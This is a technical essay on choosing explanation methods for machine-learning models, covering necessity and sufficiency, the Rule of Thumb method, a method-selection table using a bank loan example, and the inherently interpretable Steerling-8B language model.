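Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials have about a 92% chance of detecting such a response. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

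### Necessary and sufficient features

Attributions and counterfactuals can disagree because a feature can matter in two ways. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) define a feature's value as necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the result, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed preserves the result while everything else varies. They argue that counterfactuals mainly reveal necessity, while LIME and SHAP come closer to measuring sufficiency.

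We can calculate both for the refused applicant by drawing new values at random from the bank's other applicants, independently for each feature:

| Feature | Changing it alone reverses the refusal | Keeping it alone preserves the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 98% |
| Rent | 0% | 50% |
| Length of record | 2% | 40% |

The bank refuses half of all applicants, so the figure of 50% for rent means rent has no effect. The figure for length of record is below 50% because it helped the applicant.

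The researchers measured the two properties with counterfactual searches on three datasets about income and credit. On the German Credit data, which have 20 features, a search that could change only one of the three features ranked highest by LIME or SHAP found a counterfactual less than half the time. A search that could change all the other 17 features almost always found one, but the comparison is uneven because this search had many more features to change. Keeping a top feature fixed almost never prevented the search from finding a counterfactual, so the researchers concluded that the top features were not sufficient either.

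That conclusion depends on a strict measure of sufficiency. The refused applicant's income preserves the refusal in 98% of random draws, but a search can always reverse the refusal by raising length of record. Income is therefore sufficient in typical cases but not in all possible ones. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) proposes a framework for logical, probabilistic and causal versions of both properties. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) relates masks that preserve a result to sufficiency and masks that destroy it to necessity.

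Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues recommend using both feature attribution and counterfactual explanations. In a model of hospital admissions with 222 features, the attribution methods LIME and SHAP ranked patients' complaints and demographic details highest, respectively, while the counterfactual method DiCE ranked the nurses' initial assessments highest. An analyst who used only LIME could have missed a possible fairness problem in the model's use of demographic details.

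### Predictive features and features the model responds to

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, separate how strongly a model's output responds to a feature from how well the feature predicts that output. Their method fits one function fⱼ to each feature so that

f(x) ≈ G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ),

where G is a constant and the sum runs over whichever features are known. During fitting, the method hides features at random, so that the approximation has to work with any subset. The value of fⱼ(xⱼ) is roughly how much someone should revise their guess about the output on learning that feature. (For a classifier, the sum also goes through a sigmoid.)

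If the method hides each loan feature half the time, the refused applicant's scores are −1.49 for income, −1.02 for rent and 0.5 for length of record. Rent gets a large negative score because it predicts the bank's decisions, although changing it would not alter any decision.

Rawal and colleagues see this as an advantage for science. They altered a diabetes dataset so that age was uncorrelated with the disease, then trained a model on it. Their method gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. They count this against SHAP and LIME, but the model may have responded to age. A feature that is uncorrelated with the outcome can still matter in combination with others. For example, if an outcome is the product of two independent features centred on zero, Rawal and colleagues' additive formula gives both features zero importance.

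Rule of Thumb has a clearer advantage when a developer may be hiding something, because it uses only real inputs. A dishonest developer can build a model that uses race for real applicants but switches to a harmless feature when it detects the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME create. In ten experiments with such models, SHAP and LIME ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of cases, with one exception. Rule of Thumb ranked it first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment.

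### Choosing a method

These results suggest starting from the decision that the explanation has to support:

1. Write down the decision and which finding would change it.
2. If a few runs of the model can answer the question directly, run them.
3. Otherwise choose a method for that question, and fix the output, baseline or distance before looking at any results.
4. Repeat the calculation with other random samples and at least one other reasonable baseline.
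5. Use a second method that could contradict the first.

| Purpose | Start with | Access and computation | What it cannot reveal | Check with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a shortcut | Adding or removing the suspected signal in many inputs | Running the model twice per input | Shortcuts that nobody thought to test | Gradient maps or masks, to suggest other suspects |
| Learning about the world | Retraining without single features and correlated groups | The training data and many training runs | Causes, or what a particular model uses | The generalised covariance measure, then an experiment if possible |
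| Justifying a decision to a person | Occlusion or Shapley values with independent replacement | One run per feature for occlusion, often hundreds for Shapley values | Whether the decision was right, or what would reverse it | A counterfactual for each feature named |
| Advising what to change | Counterfactual search over changes the person can make | Many runs or gradients; the full model for a proof | Side effects of the change, or what a future model will do | The same advice tested on retrained models |
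| Locating a behaviour in a network | Attribution patching, then exact patching of the top components | All parameters and activations; three passes per pair of prompts, then one run per component | Backup components and alternative circuits | Learned masks from several random starts |

An engineer who suspects a shortcut should test for it directly, because attribution maps have a poor record of revealing faults that nobody suspected. If the developer might be hiding the shortcut, the engineer should compare the model's outputs on real inputs with and without the suspected signal, since a model designed to hide the shortcut may detect artificial inputs and respond to them differently.

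Scientists often use SHAP to learn about the world, although it describes one trained model. Rawal and colleagues examined 1,151 articles that combined explainable AI with science and found that 4.9% used explanations to propose hypotheses, 70% of them with SHAP. Another model that predicts equally well might lead to a different hypothesis. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. If one accurate model relies more on income and another more on rent, a faithful ranking must either change between the models or leave the two features unranked. It is safer to report the importance of income and rent as a group.

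When a bank explains a refusal to an applicant, it should name the baseline in plain words, such as "compared with our average applicant". European law may require more than a single counterfactual, and giving both attributions and counterfactuals answers more of the questions the applicant might ask. To advise the applicant on what to change, the bank should run a separate search instead of deriving the advice from Shapley values, and it should run the model on the exact record it recommends.

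The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of method when locating a behaviour in a language model. Approximate scores are useful for deciding which components to test exactly.

Auditors who can see a model's past decisions but cannot run it often train an imitation and explain that instead. Rawal and colleagues built five imitations of Amazon's product rankings, with accuracies between 69% and 72%, and found that the SHAP and LIME explanations varied considerably between them. Rule of Thumb, which needs only the recorded decisions, indicated that products sold by Amazon itself might get better positions. This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the ranking system uses the seller's identity.

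Computing time can also limit which method is practical. By default, SHAP makes 500 calls to the model for each explanation and LIME makes 5,000. For a language model that predicted court rulings, SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per explanation on a computer without a graphics processor. Rule of Thumb took 1,160 seconds for the first explanation and less than a ten-thousandth of a second for each one after that.

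### Building an interpretable model instead

Some researchers think it is better to avoid post-hoc explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published by a team at Guide Labs in August 2026, argues that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing makes the model respond sensibly to a missing word or organise its activations into ideas that people recognise. Post-hoc methods depend on such properties. Models with the same accuracy can also have contradictory explanations.

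The team trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to have these properties. Training hid words at random, so a hidden word is a familiar input. The team also labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts and added a layer that splits the score for each possible next token y exactly:

score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y).

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts do not explain. An engineer can strengthen or weaken a concept and see the output change.

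Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, the added structure reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant as scale increased. These results weaken the common assumption that an interpretable model must perform much worse, but they don't show whether the pattern continues in models far larger than 8 billion parameters.

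The usual reply, which Kim and Doshi-Velez gave in 2021, is that many people have to explain a model that already exists. The Guide Labs team also says that its approach does not make the whole network transparent. The concepts' contributions add up exactly, but a large neural network still computes how active each concept is. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, so its label would be incomplete even though its contribution was correct.

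Even when a model is readable, its users have to choose which question to ask. Anyone can read the loan model's formula, but the rows of the first table still differ. The bank would have to decide whether to tell the applicant what lowered the score or what would raise it.
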